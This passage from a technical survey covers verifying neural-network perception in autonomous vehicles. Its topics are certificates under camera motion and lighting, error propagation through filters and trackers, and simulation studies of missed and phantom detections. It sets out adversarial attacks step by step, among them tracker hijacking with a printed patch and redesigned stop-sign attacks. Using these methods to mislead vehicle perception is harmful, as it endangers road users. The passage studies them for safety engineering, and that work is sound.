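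One remedy is to certify camera movements. For a flat object, such as a runway or a road sign, a formula called a *homography* gives the picture the camera would take from a slightly different place or angle. Durand and colleagues at Joby Aviation and Safe Intelligence used homographies to bound every pixel over a range of movements, then passed the bounds to a complete verifier.

One test of such a certificate used a network that decides whether a runway is visible. Only 16 per cent of the test pictures could be certified for movements of 10 centimetres, and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree. The Illinois group's simulated landing aircraft flies 10 centimetres in a hundredth of a second. The network had not been trained for robustness, so much better figures may be possible. But its task is also easier than estimating a position, because only its yes-or-no answer has to stay the same.

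The computation is slow even for tiny images. Bounding the pixel values of a 32-by-32 image for rotations of up to 5 degrees within the image plane took an average of 99 seconds on a laptop.

For a position estimate, the certificate would also need a different form. If the camera moves 10 centimetres to the left, the correct offset changes by 10 centimetres, so a network whose output barely changes is wrong. The proof has to bound the difference between the estimate and the true offset as the camera moves. The methods with a camera model do this for whole sets of states.

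The alternative is to certify each frame as it arrives. Smoothing allows this in principle, but it takes thousands of network runs per frame. Certifying every frame covers the ones the vehicle actually meets, but those frames have no labels, so their nominal error is unknown. An engineer therefore needs evidence, which a certificate does not provide, that the nominal error on the road stays within the range measured in tests.

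### Glare, fog and people on the apron

Luo, Wei and colleagues argue that a small bound on the pixel norm is the wrong way to describe most real disturbances. Such a bound lets every pixel change independently but only slightly, whereas glare, fog and motion blur change many pixels together and by a lot. A bound large enough to include glare would also include images in which any object has vanished, so no network could be certified against it.

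Their remedy is to pick some altered pictures and certify all the blends between them and the original. The darkest and brightest versions are enough to cover a range of brightness, because every level in between is a blend of the two (except where pixels are already fully black or white, as in glare). The same method roughly covers small shifts in colour, and it can represent dust on the lens or motion blur if someone supplies examples. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't cover a moving camera or a moving object. Blending a picture of an empty apron with one of a person on it produces a half-transparent person in the same spot, not a person two metres further along.

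The blends that Luo and Liu certified are still mild, with brightness changes of at most 2 steps on a scale of 255 (under 1 per cent) and contrast changes of at most 1 per cent. By comparison, the landing studies at Illinois varied the ambient light between 0.2 and 1.2 times its normal level.

Each additional altered picture also makes the proof harder. With one object partly covering the aeroplane and a tolerance of 10 degrees, the tool certified 95 per cent of the pictures in an average of 40 seconds. With four such objects, it certified 52 per cent in 231 seconds. Random sampling found no failures in either case, so much of the drop may come from looser enclosures rather than worse estimates.

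Certified changes can therefore be brought closer to real weather, but someone has to decide in advance which changes matter and supply pictures of them. Sampled conformance tests have the same limitation. Unlike those tests, the proof covers everything between the chosen pictures.

### Certificates that are wrong by chance

Bound propagation has no random element, but smoothing does, because the software estimates the percentiles or the variance from a finite number of noisy copies. With some probability, at most α, the estimates are so far out that the stated ε is too small. At ten pictures a second, a vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour. With α = 0.001, the expected number of invalid certificates is

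36,000 × 0.001 = 36 an hour, at most

The calculation doesn't require the failures to be independent, because expected values add even when events are dependent. If the software certifies two numbers separately in each frame, such as offset and heading, the limit is 72 expected failures an hour. Zhang and Frank used α = 0.1 in their main comparisons, which would allow 3,600 an hour.

An invalid certificate means that some change within the radius could move the output by more than ε. The change that actually occurs may still be harmless, but a proof that assumes a valid certificate in every frame doesn't apply to a drive in which any certificate is invalid.

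This problem is the easiest to fix. In the lane example, with 5,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, the software has to use about the 71st percentile instead of the 69th to allow for sampling error, which raises ε from 4.0 to 4.5 centimetres. Lowering α to one in a billion with the same number of copies raises ε only to about 4.9 centimetres, and the expected number of invalid certificates falls to one in 28,000 hours of driving.

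The calculation works for the median because Chiang and colleagues determine the percentiles with the exact binomial formula, which is valid for any number of copies. Zhang and Frank's newer method has no such formula, and its confidence intervals assume that the estimates of variance and gradient follow a normal distribution, which is true only in the limit of infinitely many copies. When Zhang and Frank attacked 100 certified digits, they found two for which a change smaller than the certified radius moved the output by more than 10 degrees, which is within the 5 per cent failure rate they had allowed for. At an allowed failure rate of one in a billion, however, the intervals depend on the extreme tail of the distribution, where the normal approximation is least reliable and no practical test could check it.

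If the software draws new noise for every frame, sampling failures are independent from one frame to the next, so long runs of them are very unlikely. The nominal error can persist across frames, since a misaligned camera shifts the estimate in every frame.

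## How bounded frame errors pass through a filter or tracker

If a controller has no memory and every percept lies in M(x), errors that are correlated across frames do not invalidate the guarantee, because the correctness condition already covers every sequence of allowed percepts.

Few vehicles act on one frame at a time. A single frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving, so the software has to compare several, and their errors combine.

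### Adding the filter to the invariant

Let s stand for everything the filter stores, such as its current estimates of offset and heading. At each step, the filter combines s with the new percept z, and the controller acts on the result:

s(t+1) = F( s(t), z(t) )

x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( s(t+1) ) )

The invariant R′ is now a set of pairs (x, s). Correctness requires that for every pair in R′ and every percept in M(x), the next pair is also in R′. The three-line safety proof then works as before.

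But R′ has to contain every filter state that conforming percepts can produce, including those that follow a long run of errors in one direction. The cart may be at the lane centre while its filter estimate is 10 centimetres to the left, and the next step has to be safe from that state too. For the lane-keeping cart, a grid over both filter estimates multiplied the number of cells by 400. A bound on the filter's error rules out most of these cells. Each of the 20 offset intervals is 12 centimetres wide, so if the estimated offset is always within 10 centimetres of the true offset, it can fall into at most three of them for any given true offset.

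The contract can also depend on s, which allows larger errors when the filter is accurate. The exact value of s is in the vehicle's memory, but its distance from the truth is unknown, so in practice an engineer needs a bound on the filter's error that holds whatever happened in earlier frames.

### Two formulas for a linear filter

A linear filter outputs a weighted sum of past measurements. If the vehicle moves as the filter's motion model predicts, the output error is the same weighted sum of the measurement errors, Σwᵢeᵢ. To find the weights, an engineer can feed the filter one measurement error of size 1 and record its effect on the output at each later step.

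If every measurement error is at most ε, then

output error ≤ ε × Σ|wᵢ|

The output reaches this bound when every error has its maximum size and the same sign as its weight. If the errors are instead independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the output has a standard deviation of

σ × √(Σwᵢ²)

Per-frame certificates supply ε for the first formula. They don't establish that the errors are independent, so they don't justify the second. Σ|wᵢ| describes the worst effect that any sequence of bounded errors can have on a filter, as the sensitivity G does for the whole loop in the proof of Dean and colleagues.

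A smoothing filter reduces independent random errors but not a constant error. Suppose the filter moves its estimate of the lane offset a tenth of the way towards each new measurement. Its weights on successively older measurements are then 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which add up to 1. If the true offset is constant and each measurement is within 10 centimetres of it, the output is too, and a constant error of 10 centimetres passes through in full. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres shrink to a standard deviation of about 2.3 centimetres. If the cart also drifts sideways by up to 1 centimetre per frame and the filter doesn't predict this, the lag raises the worst-case error bound from 10 to 19 centimetres.

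A Kalman filter works in the same way but chooses the fraction K anew at every step. For a single quantity that the filter measures directly,

K = P / (P + R)

where R is the error variance that the designer expects in a measurement and P is the variance that the filter calculates for its own prediction. After the update, P shrinks to (1 − K)P. No measurement appears in these formulas. P depends on how many measurements arrived, and stays the same whether they were right or wrong. Suppose a filter estimates a fixed offset from 100 frames, with an expected deviation of 10 centimetres per frame. It reports a deviation of about 1 centimetre. If all 100 frames share an error of 10 centimetres, the estimate is off by ten times the reported figure. A controller that sets its safety margin from P would therefore trust the estimate most after a long run of identical errors.

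### Speed from successive distances

Suppose a camera measures the distance to the car ahead ten times a second, and certificates and labels together guarantee an error of at most 0.5 metres in each frame. The software needs the closing speed, the rate at which the distance shrinks. It estimates this from the slope of a least-squares line through the latest 11 distances, which span one second.

A measurement taken t seconds from the middle of this second has the weight t/1.1, where 1.1 is the sum of the squares of the 11 times. Σ|w| is therefore 3.0/1.1 = 2.73, and √(Σw²) is 0.95. The same bound of 0.5 metres allows very different speed errors:

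- A constant error causes none, because it moves the line without tilting it.
- An error that drifts steadily from −0.5 to +0.5 metres looks exactly like motion at 1.0 metres per second.
- If the first five errors are −0.5 and the last five +0.5, the speed is wrong by 1.36 metres per second. This is the worst case.
- Independent errors, equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.5 and +0.5, give a standard deviation of 0.275 metres per second.

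A single jump in the error can cause the worst pattern. For instance, the network might first mistake a bicycle rack for the back of the car ahead, placing the car half a metre too close, and then mistake the rear window for it, placing the car half a metre too far away.

The braking contract allows a combined margin of 5 metres for distance and speed errors. At 20 metres per second, underestimating the speed by 1.36 metres per second shortens the computed stopping distance by 5.07 metres. The worst error pattern also ends with the distance overestimated by 0.5 metres, which brings the total to 5.57 metres, so the proof fails even though every frame has a valid certificate.

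The engineer can change the filter. The table compares three ways to compute the speed, with speeds in metres per second. The drift runs from −0.5 to +0.5 metres over the whole window, and the last two columns are for braking at 20 metres per second.

| Method | Steady drift | Worst pattern | Independent errors (deviation) | Margin used in the worst case | Largest safe error per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
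| Least squares, 11 frames | 1.0 | 1.36 | 0.28 | 5.57 m | 0.44 m |
| First and last of 11 frames | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 4.25 m | 0.59 m |
| Least squares, 21 frames | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 3.20 m | 0.78 m |

Least squares is the best linear method against independent errors, but it doesn't meet the contract here. Estimating speed from only the first and last of the 11 distances does, with a worst-case error of 1.0 metres per second. No weighted sum of the 11 distances that measures steady motion correctly can have a smaller worst-case error, because any such sum also counts a steady drift in the distance errors as motion.

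Using 21 frames instead of 11 roughly halves the worst error, but the slope then describes the speed one second ago. This lag doesn't matter when the car ahead is already stopped and the approaching car drives at a constant speed. If the car ahead is moving and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the lag makes the 21-frame estimate 6 metres per second too low and the 11-frame estimate 3 too low. A window of seven frames gives the smallest sum of this lag error and the worst certified error, which is still 3.9 metres per second. A filter can also estimate the acceleration, which removes the lag while the braking stays constant. Over 21 frames, this raises the worst effect of the certified errors from 0.71 to 2.7 metres per second.

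A certificate for the current frame is not enough when the filter also uses older frames. Suppose the error is at most 1 per cent of the distance. At the braking point, 43.3 metres away, the bound is 0.43 metres, which would be small enough if it held for all 11 frames. But the oldest frame was taken 63 metres away, where the error may be 0.63 metres. The worst speed error is then 1.45 metres per second, and the total of 5.8 metres exceeds the margin. The contract for a system with a filter therefore has to limit errors along the whole approach, including places where a controller without memory could tolerate almost any error.

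### Errors that persist for a while

Real errors usually fall somewhere between independent and constant. The next table uses 11 frames and a deviation of 0.29 metres per frame, as for the independent errors above. The correlation between successive frames varies across the table, and it falls geometrically as frames get further apart, so a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours becomes 0.81 two frames apart.

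| Correlation between successive frames | Deviation of the average distance error (m) | Deviation of the speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Persistence in the errors always makes the averaged distance less accurate. Errors that last a few frames distort the speed most, because they last long enough to tilt the line but not long enough to shift it as a whole. An engineer who assumes independent errors underestimates the speed error by a third at a correlation of 0.7 and overestimates it at 0.99. Overall accuracy on a test set doesn't show which case applies. Finding out requires measuring errors on continuous drives, separately for each quantity the filter produces.

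### Frames without a detection

All these figures apply only if the network finds the car ahead in every frame. When it misses the car, a tracker estimates the car's position from its last known speed, and drops the car after a set number of misses.

Suppose that the tracker drops a car after nine misses and that the network misses 10 per cent of frames. If misses are independent, the probability that nine given frames in a row are all misses is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. At ten frames a second, the tracker would lose the car about once in three and a half years of continuous driving. But misses usually have causes that last, such as a low sun or spray from the road. If the network still misses 10 per cent of frames overall, but each miss has a 0.9 probability of leading to another, nine in a row have a probability of

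0.1 × 0.9⁸ = 0.043

and the tracker loses the car about every 23 seconds. On a test set of single pictures, both networks score 90 per cent.

A tracker that keeps tracking the car through nine missed detections can still have the wrong position and speed for it, because the next detection arrives one second after the last one. If the car ahead braked at 6 metres per second squared during that second, its assumed position is wrong by 3 metres and its speed by 6 metres per second.

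A contract for a tracker therefore needs a condition on runs of missed detections, such as "never more than four misses in a row". Per-frame certificates can prove this for a recorded drive. Each certificate shows that the network still detects the car in that frame under every allowed change to the image. If no more than four frames in a row lack a certificate, the condition holds for the whole drive under all those changes. The share of certified frames is not enough to prove this, because the uncertified frames may be consecutive.

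Păsăreanu and colleagues include a perception model for the taxiing aircraft that, like that of Peper and colleagues, draws each error independently and so underestimates the probability of runs of errors. It sorts the aircraft's sideways position into three classes and assigns fixed probabilities to the network's outputs in each. In one class, the output is wrong with probability 0.398, so the model assigns a probability of only 1 per cent to five wrong outputs in a row while the aircraft stays in that class.

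### Detections matched to the wrong object

A bound on position also doesn't say which object a detection belongs to. Trackers commonly match the detection nearest to the predicted position and ignore any outside a certain radius, the *gate*. Suppose that the prediction is within η of the tracked car's true position, and that every detection is within ε of the object it shows. The right detection is then at most η + ε from the prediction, so the gate needs that radius. A detection of a second car stays outside the gate if the distance D between the two cars satisfies

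D > 2(η + ε)

Under this condition, the tracker can't take the second car for the first, even in frames where the network misses the first one.

η grows with every missed frame. Suppose the last estimate was off by up to 0.5 metres in position and 1.36 metres per second in speed, and the tracked car may since have braked or accelerated at up to 6 metres per second every second. One frame later, η is 0.67 metres, and the cars have to be more than 2.3 metres apart. After nine misses, η is 4.9 metres and the necessary separation is 10.7. A run of misses thus weakens the tracker's protection against wrong matches as well as its position estimate, and some attacks on trackers exploit this link.

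A wrong match can also persist after the errors that caused it stop. The 11-frame speed estimate is accurate again after 11 good frames, and the smoothing filter has lost 90 per cent of its error after 22. But a tracker that has switched to another car may follow it indefinitely, even if every frame has a small, valid error bound.

### Verifying the network and the filter together

Each frame can contain several detections, so a tool that verifies a tracker has to search through sequences of choices among them. *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* (2020) describes this search for a system that tracks a ground vehicle in high-resolution aerial video. Neural networks detect a set of candidate locations in each frame, and a Kalman filter uses one of them as its next measurement. The paper represents the system as a graph whose nodes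 are possible filter states and whose edges are possible next steps, each with a numerical score. Verification then means finding the path with the best or worst total score under given constraints.

They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. With three possible locations per frame, 20 frames allow 3.5 billion paths. Pruning can greatly reduce this number, but no pruning rule is known to work in every case.

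The study distinguishes *robustness*, the ability to keep working as expected while the input is disturbed, from *resilience*, the ability to recover at least part of that function after a failure. The smoothing filter always recovers, though slowly, but the tracker that follows the wrong car does not.

In the experiments, a single Kalman filter tracked well on unaltered images but sometimes did worse when an attack altered what the networks detected. The verification algorithm returned examples of these failures, and the researchers used them to redesign the system, adding several filters that match detections jointly, a runtime monitor, or both. These changes improved robustness without reducing tracking precision. An engineer can therefore sometimes meet a contract by changing the tracker and leaving the networks as they are, just as Lin and colleagues did by retuning the controller of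 the taxiing aircraft.

An earlier study of the same type of system, *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020), defines a system as reliable on an image sequence if no attacker can change the images so that the track moves more than a threshold away from the original. This handles correlation between frames well, because the attacker may choose the changes in all frames together. But like a per-frame certificate, the definition leaves out the nominal error. It compares the track with the one from unaltered images, not with the vehicle's true path, so a system that follows the wrong vehicle with or without an attack would count as reliable.

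The alternative is to bound the filter's output and ignore how the filter works. Lin and colleagues allow for a filter in the general form of their reachability analysis, but for the calculation they add an error from a box directly to the true state and argue that a large enough box covers every case. An engineer with per-frame bounds could set the size of this box to ε × Σ|w|, plus an allowance for lag. The resulting proof would cover the filter without adding grid dimensions.

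It would also be more cautious than necessary, because the box allows the error to jump instantly from one extreme to the other. With ε at 10 centimetres and a steady offset, the smoothing filter's error changes by at most 2 centimetres per frame and takes seven frames to change sign. To account for this, the analysis would have to include the filter's errors in offset and heading as two more variables. At the resolution Lin and colleagues used for the taxiing aircraft, the grid would grow from a million points to ten billion.

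### Filters that store a set

A *set-membership filter*, or set-based observer, stores all the states that the vehicle could be in. In each frame, it moves this set forward through the equations of motion, with an allowance for unknown accelerations, and keeps only the states that are compatible with the new measurement:

X(t+1) = forward( X(t) ) ∩ Y(t+1)

Y is the set of states consistent with the measurement and its error bound, so it is the output of an inverse perception contract. If X(t) contains the true state and every bound is valid, X(t+1) also contains the true state, no matter how the errors are correlated.

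Such a filter gives tighter estimates when errors vary, but it doesn't assume that they do. Suppose the cart's offset is steady and each measurement is within 10 centimetres of the truth. If the error is always 6 centimetres to the right, every frame allows offsets from 4 centimetres left of the true value to 16 right of it, so the set of possible offsets stays 20 centimetres wide. If the error alternates between 6 centimetres left and 6 right, only offsets within 4 centimetres of the truth fit both measurements. In the speed example, the speeds that fit the 11 distances span at most 2.0 metres per second, so the midpoint of their range is off by at most 1.0, compared with 1.36 for least squares.

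If no state is compatible with all the measurements, the set is empty, which shows that a bound or the motion model is wrong. This check can miss a persistent violation. If every measurement is 15 centimetres too far right, the measurements are consistent with one another, and the set excludes the true state without any alarm. A single invalid bound can also have lasting effects, because the filter restores states it has removed only as far as the allowance for unknown motion widens the set. This matters when smoothing certificates fail up to 36 times an hour. A least-squares filter over 11 frames, by contrast, drops each bad frame after about a second, so at most 396 of its 36,000 hourly outputs use an invalid bound.

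The set-membership filter needs a trustworthy set Y from each image. In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) compute one for a camera that sees an object of known shape, such as a runway marking. Before the flight, they divide all camera positions and angles into boxes. For each box, they calculate which pixels the object could light up from any pose inside it. When an image arrives, the program discards every box inconsistent with the lit pixels, then uses the object's corners to shrink the remaining boxes to a set that still contains the true pose.

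The guarantee covers the distance from the truth, so there is no separate nominal error to estimate. It assumes that the object is clearly visible, that its shape is known up to a stated uncertainty, and that noise alters at most a set number of pixels and never erases the object's edges. The team used an event-based camera, which records changes in brightness and detects edges well.

Tests of the method used 100 synthetic images of a landing and 138 real images of a road sign. The computed set contained the true pose every time. For the landing, it filled on average between 0.16 and 0.64 per cent of the volume of all the poses considered, depending on the marking. For the real images, the average was 5.5 per cent, or 1.2 per cent after noise removal. Because a pose has six coordinates, a set that fills 0.16 per cent of the volume and is equally narrow in all six still covers about a third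 of the range in each.

Ladner and colleagues suggest that their sets could feed a set-based observer, but they didn't build one. Speed would be an obstacle because their program took 2 to 3 seconds per image. If an aircraft has an unknown acceleration of up to 1 metre per second squared, a 2.1-second delay adds 2.2 metres of position uncertainty in each direction. They expect faster software and graphics processors to speed up the program considerably.

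Shoukry had earlier worked on a related method for landing. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, used a geometric camera model to find the region that could have produced the runway in an image. Their system accepts a learned network's estimate if it lies in this region, and otherwise replaces it with the region's centre. The final error is then at most

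4 × L × δ

where δ is the radius of a region in image coordinates, and L converts a difference in image coordinates into a difference in position and pitch. Two points in the same region differ by at most 2δ in each of four image coordinates, so their straight-line distance is at most √4 × 2δ = 4δ. The network can be arbitrarily bad without affecting this bound.

The paper calls the part that isolates the runway a filter, but it cleans one image at a time and doesn't combine frames. The laboratory test used 1,320 images of a 30-centimetre model runway, recorded at 25 frames a second, and treated each image separately. The paper gives the final error for two images, 0.078 and 0.045, both below the limit. Preparing the 27 regions took about nine hours.

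The proof assumes that nothing else in the image looks like a runway and that no noise affects the pixels near the real one. Either assumption could fail for an entire approach, because a parallel taxiway with similar edges or a vehicle parked beside the runway would appear in every frame. A set-membership filter that uses these regions would then receive many invalid sets in a row, possibly consistent with one another. The filter's guarantee holds over time only as long as the assumptions hold for each image.

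### What the certificate is about

Before a filter uses a certified measurement, the engineer has to check that the certificate bounds the measurement's error. Many certificates in robotics instead prove that a program has found the best solution to a mathematical problem. *CARD* (Yushan Li, 2026) examined 404 such cases from 20 flights of a survey aircraft. In each, a program matched 16 points between two images and computed the camera movement that fitted them best. A separate checker confirmed that no other movement fitted measurably better.

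All 404 certified movements disagreed with the reference from the processed navigation data, by a median of 2.0 degrees and 21.6 metres. The certificates correctly proved that each movement was the best fit to its points, but the best fit to badly matched or badly timed points is still wrong. A filter that treated these movements as accurate measurements would have received 404 wrong inputs.

In Li's design, the vehicle therefore takes the movement from its navigation system and uses the certificate only as supporting evidence. It acts if the checker confirms the certificate and at least 3 of the 16 points agree with the navigation system. The navigation movements differed from the reference by a median of 1 centimetre, but the reference probably relies on some of the same sensors, which would make the agreement weaker evidence of accuracy. Requiring three points is also a weak test, since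 the other 13 may disagree.

The design also records when each proof arrives and how long it remains valid. An action that stays the same for several seconds may need a new proof each time the old one expires. Slow proofs are also a problem for filters. If a proof takes two seconds and the camera delivers ten frames a second, 20 newer measurements arrive before the first has been checked. The filter must either wait, which adds lag, or use measurements whose bounds have not yet been proved.

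## Experiments that put errors and attacks into the perception stream

According to the formulas for filters and trackers, the timing of errors can matter as much as their size. Researchers can test this by feeding the driving software deliberately wrong percepts and recording what the car does. They usually work in a simulator, where they can set each error exactly and repeat the same drive without it.

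### Gaps in the detection of the car ahead

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues connected the driving simulator LGSVL to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving program. They bypassed Apollo's perception and gave its planner the simulator's list of objects after a *perception error model* had altered it. In the first tests, the car approached another vehicle on a straight road and followed it to a red light. The vehicle ahead drove at an average of 7, 10 or 15 metres per second. Its position was exact whenever it was on the list, but some of the time it was missing.

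A two-state Markov chain determined when the vehicle was detected and when it was missed. At every step, the chain switched state with a fixed probability that depended only on its present state. The researchers could therefore set the share of time in which the vehicle was detected separately from the average time before the state changed. They varied the share from 0 to 100 per cent and the average time up to 10 seconds, with at least 30 runs per experiment.

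The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection share up to about 75 per cent, then levelled off. The length of the gaps had a much stronger effect. Even with a low detection share, the car could avoid a collision if every gap was short enough. The altered list went straight to the planner, so no tracker could bridge the gaps. The result therefore applies to gaps in a tracker's output, which are usually rarer than gaps in a detector's.

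Developers often state requirements as a rate per frame, for example "detect the car ahead in 99 per cent of frames". Suppose a car follows 30 metres behind another, both travelling at 15 metres per second, and the car ahead brakes to a stop. If both cars brake equally hard, the second must start braking within 2 seconds of the first, so failing to detect the car ahead for more than 2 seconds after it starts braking causes a collision. The table shows how often detection gaps this long occur when a Markov chain models detections at ten frames a second.

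| Frames with a detection | Average length of a gap | One gap of 2 seconds or more every |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 s | 2.4 days |
| 90% | 0.2 s | 12 days |
| 90% | 0.5 s | 6 minutes |
| 90% | 2 s | 53 seconds |
| 99% | 2 s | 9 minutes |

The network in the first row would fail the 99 per cent requirement, and the one in the last row would pass. A tracker's contract needs a limit on the length of gaps anyway, and that limit also has to depend on speed and distance. The Markov chain is a simplification, because its chance of recovery is the same in every frame, however long the gap has lasted.

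### Errors in position and speed

A limit on gaps is not enough either. In another test by Piazzoni and colleagues, a pedestrian crossed the road in front of the car. The error model reported the pedestrian's exact position in every frame, but in each frame the pedestrian had some probability of appearing as a new object. Without a history, Apollo could not calculate a walking speed. As the probability of appearing as a new object approached one half, Apollo no longer predicted that the pedestrian would enter its path, and it did not brake. At one half, an object has about a one in a thousand chance of keeping its identity through 11 frames, the window used earlier to estimate speed.

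Every frame in this test would pass any per-frame check of detection or position. The failure came from the tracker's identity and speed outputs, which a contract also has to cover. Brief losses did little harm in the next test because the other vehicle was always in the car's lane, so its position alone was enough reason to brake.

The team also added random errors to the pedestrian's position, with standard deviations of up to 12 per cent of the distance and 1.5 degrees of angle, which made no major difference to safety. However, the errors were independent from frame to frame, which is the mildest case. Overestimating the distance by 12 per cent in every frame would give an error of 5.2 metres at 43.3 metres, more than the buffer in the braking contract.

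Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, tested a persistent error. They simulated a car with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, a tracker, and simple rules for braking and following. When perception overestimated distances by 20 per cent throughout, the car braked half a second late on average on the highway. In 18.7 per cent of runs, it came within a second of a collision.

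Missing detections were worse. When the car ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 per cent of the highway runs ended in a collision, while none did without the error. The collisions happened after the car had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a newly detected object. These figures need some caution. The emergency brake was set to act when a collision was less than 1.2 seconds away, and it acted in 6.1 per cent of the undisturbed runs. That is hard to reconcile with the shortest time to collision reported for those runs, which was 1.6 seconds.

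Falsely detected "phantom" obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of highway runs, and in most of these cases the phantom had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Ganiuly and colleagues suggest braking only after a detection has persisted for a short time. This would filter out many phantoms, but it could lengthen the delay in braking for a real car that has just reappeared.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared six types of error in 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights. Without added errors, about one run in a hundred ended in a collision. Missed vehicles multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, a blind region by 4.9, a rotated view by 2.5, phantom vehicles by 2.2 and delayed percepts by 1.8. Wrong distances to the junction had no statistically significant effect on collisions, even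 though the error, which was fixed for each run, could reach 100 per cent of the distance.

These ratios average over very different runs. In half of the settings, the software chose at random, once at the start of a run, whether to apply the error throughout or not at all. The probability of applying it was between 1 and 50 per cent. On average, about four in five of those runs contained no added error, so the ratios understate how dangerous an error is when it occurs. In the other half, the software chose again every 14.5 milliseconds, so even at 50 per cent a vehicle would almost never be missing for half a second at a stretch. The design covers errors that flicker and errors that last for the whole run, but not the gaps of a few seconds that Piazzoni and colleagues could produce with their Markov chain.

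*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes duration into account when scoring false detections in recorded drives from nuScenes, a public dataset. One false detection that called for gentle braking of 1.46 metres per second squared over 24 frames scored 17.5 metres per second. Another called for 6.4 metres per second squared over only 3 frames and scored 9.5. The scores match braking strength multiplied by duration, at two labelled frames a second, so they roughly give the speed that the car would needlessly lose. A count of false detections per frame would also rank the first one higher, but it would ignore how hard each one makes the car brake.

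### Taking over a track

An attacker can time errors to suit the tracker. With common settings for 30-frame-per-second video, a tracker starts a new track after 6 frames with a detection and deletes a track after 60 frames without one. An attacker who only hides a car from the detector therefore has to succeed in 60 consecutive frames to get its track deleted.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found a much shorter way, which they call *tracker hijacking*. It uses a printed pattern, or *patch*, on the back of the target car:

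1. In one frame, the patch makes the detector miss the car and report a box of similar shape slightly to one side. The shift is small enough for the tracker to match the false box to the car's existing track.
2. The Kalman filter interprets the shift as movement and gives the track a sideways speed.
3. When the patch stops working, the track continues to move sideways. The detector finds the real car again, but the car is now too far from the predicted position to match.
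4. The tracker keeps the false track for up to 60 frames, or 2 seconds. It ignores the real car until it has seen it in 6 frames, which takes 0.2 seconds.

The sideways speed can be large because the frames are close together. A shift of 20 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second looks like movement at 6 metres per second. Even if the filter's estimate includes only a third of that speed, the track moves 2 metres in the following second, enough to leave a lane or enter one.

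The researchers drew 100 random clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset and picked 20 suitable ones by hand. In ten, the goal was to move a parked car's track into the road, and in the other ten it was to move the track of a car ahead out of the way. They used YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. The attack needed 2 to 3 consecutive frames on average. With 3 frames it succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only hid the car succeeded in at most about 25 per cent of cases. One frame was enough in 50 or 30 per cent of cases, depending on how much measurement noise the filter's designer had assumed.

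An attack counted as successful if the real car no longer matched any existing track when the attack stopped, which does not by itself mean a collision. When the attack makes the car ahead seem to move out of the way, the tracker has no track of the real car for at least 0.2 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a 0.2-second delay uses 4 metres of the braking contract's 5-metre buffer, so the car would still stop in time if all other percepts were exact. Making a parked car seem to pull out is probably more dangerous, because the false track can last 2 seconds and cause an emergency stop in moving traffic.

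The tracker's long memory protects it against missed frames but also keeps the false track alive. Shortening the memory from 60 frames to 5 limits the effect of a hijacking, but five missed frames in a row are then enough to delete a real car's track.

Jia and colleagues added the patches digitally to recorded video, so the car could not react to the false tracks. *AD²* (2026), which tests attacks on driving software in simulation, calls such open-loop tests insufficient.

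### Attacks on detectors and what the car does

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested in a closed loop whether published attacks on stop signs make a car run the sign. They printed altered signs from three attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found them in each distance band. Then they made a simulated car miss the sign at the same rates. The car used a Kalman-filter tracker, Apollo's planner and a standard speed controller, and approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour.

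None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car pass the stop line, although the strongest succeeded in 71.2 per cent of frames. The tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached the last point where it could brake in time. At 30 miles an hour, this point is about 15 metres from the sign, and under one of the attacks the detector still found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

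The 71.2 per cent is also misleading because it is the average miss rate over nine distance bands, and the detector, YOLOv2, never found even an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. By the same measure, an unaltered stop sign has a "success rate" of 66 per cent.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking. For the detector YOLOv5, the average miss rate rose only from 41 to 62 per cent, but between 20 and 25 metres it rose from 12 to 93 per cent. At 35 miles an hour, the car must start braking by about 20 metres from the sign, and it ran the sign in all ten trials, up from none with the original attacks. Across the attacks, the share of trials with a violation rose by about 70 percentage points. The average miss rate per frame can therefore hide large differences in how often an attack causes a violation.

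How hard the car braked also changed the outcome. With a tracker that deletes an object after 5 missed frames, the original YOLOv5 attack caused a violation in half of the runs when the car braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, and in none when it braked at 6. A car that brakes harder can wait to brake until it is closer to the sign, where the attack works less well. Harder braking thus compensated for a weakness in perception, as expected from the correctness condition.

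Unlike some other older attacks, a T-shirt pattern designed to hide pedestrians from detectors led to collisions in about 47 per cent of runs without any redesign, and in 82 per cent after redesign.

Wang and colleagues made the simulated car miss the sign at random, with a fixed probability in each band of distance. The misses within a band were therefore independent, but misses in the original videos may have come in runs, which make a tracker far more likely to lose the sign. The first result, in which there were no violations, may therefore overstate how well the tracker works.

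*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that many commercial sign-recognition systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. The same memory would presumably help an attacker trying to fake a sign, since one false detection could be enough.

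### Small errors in a closed loop

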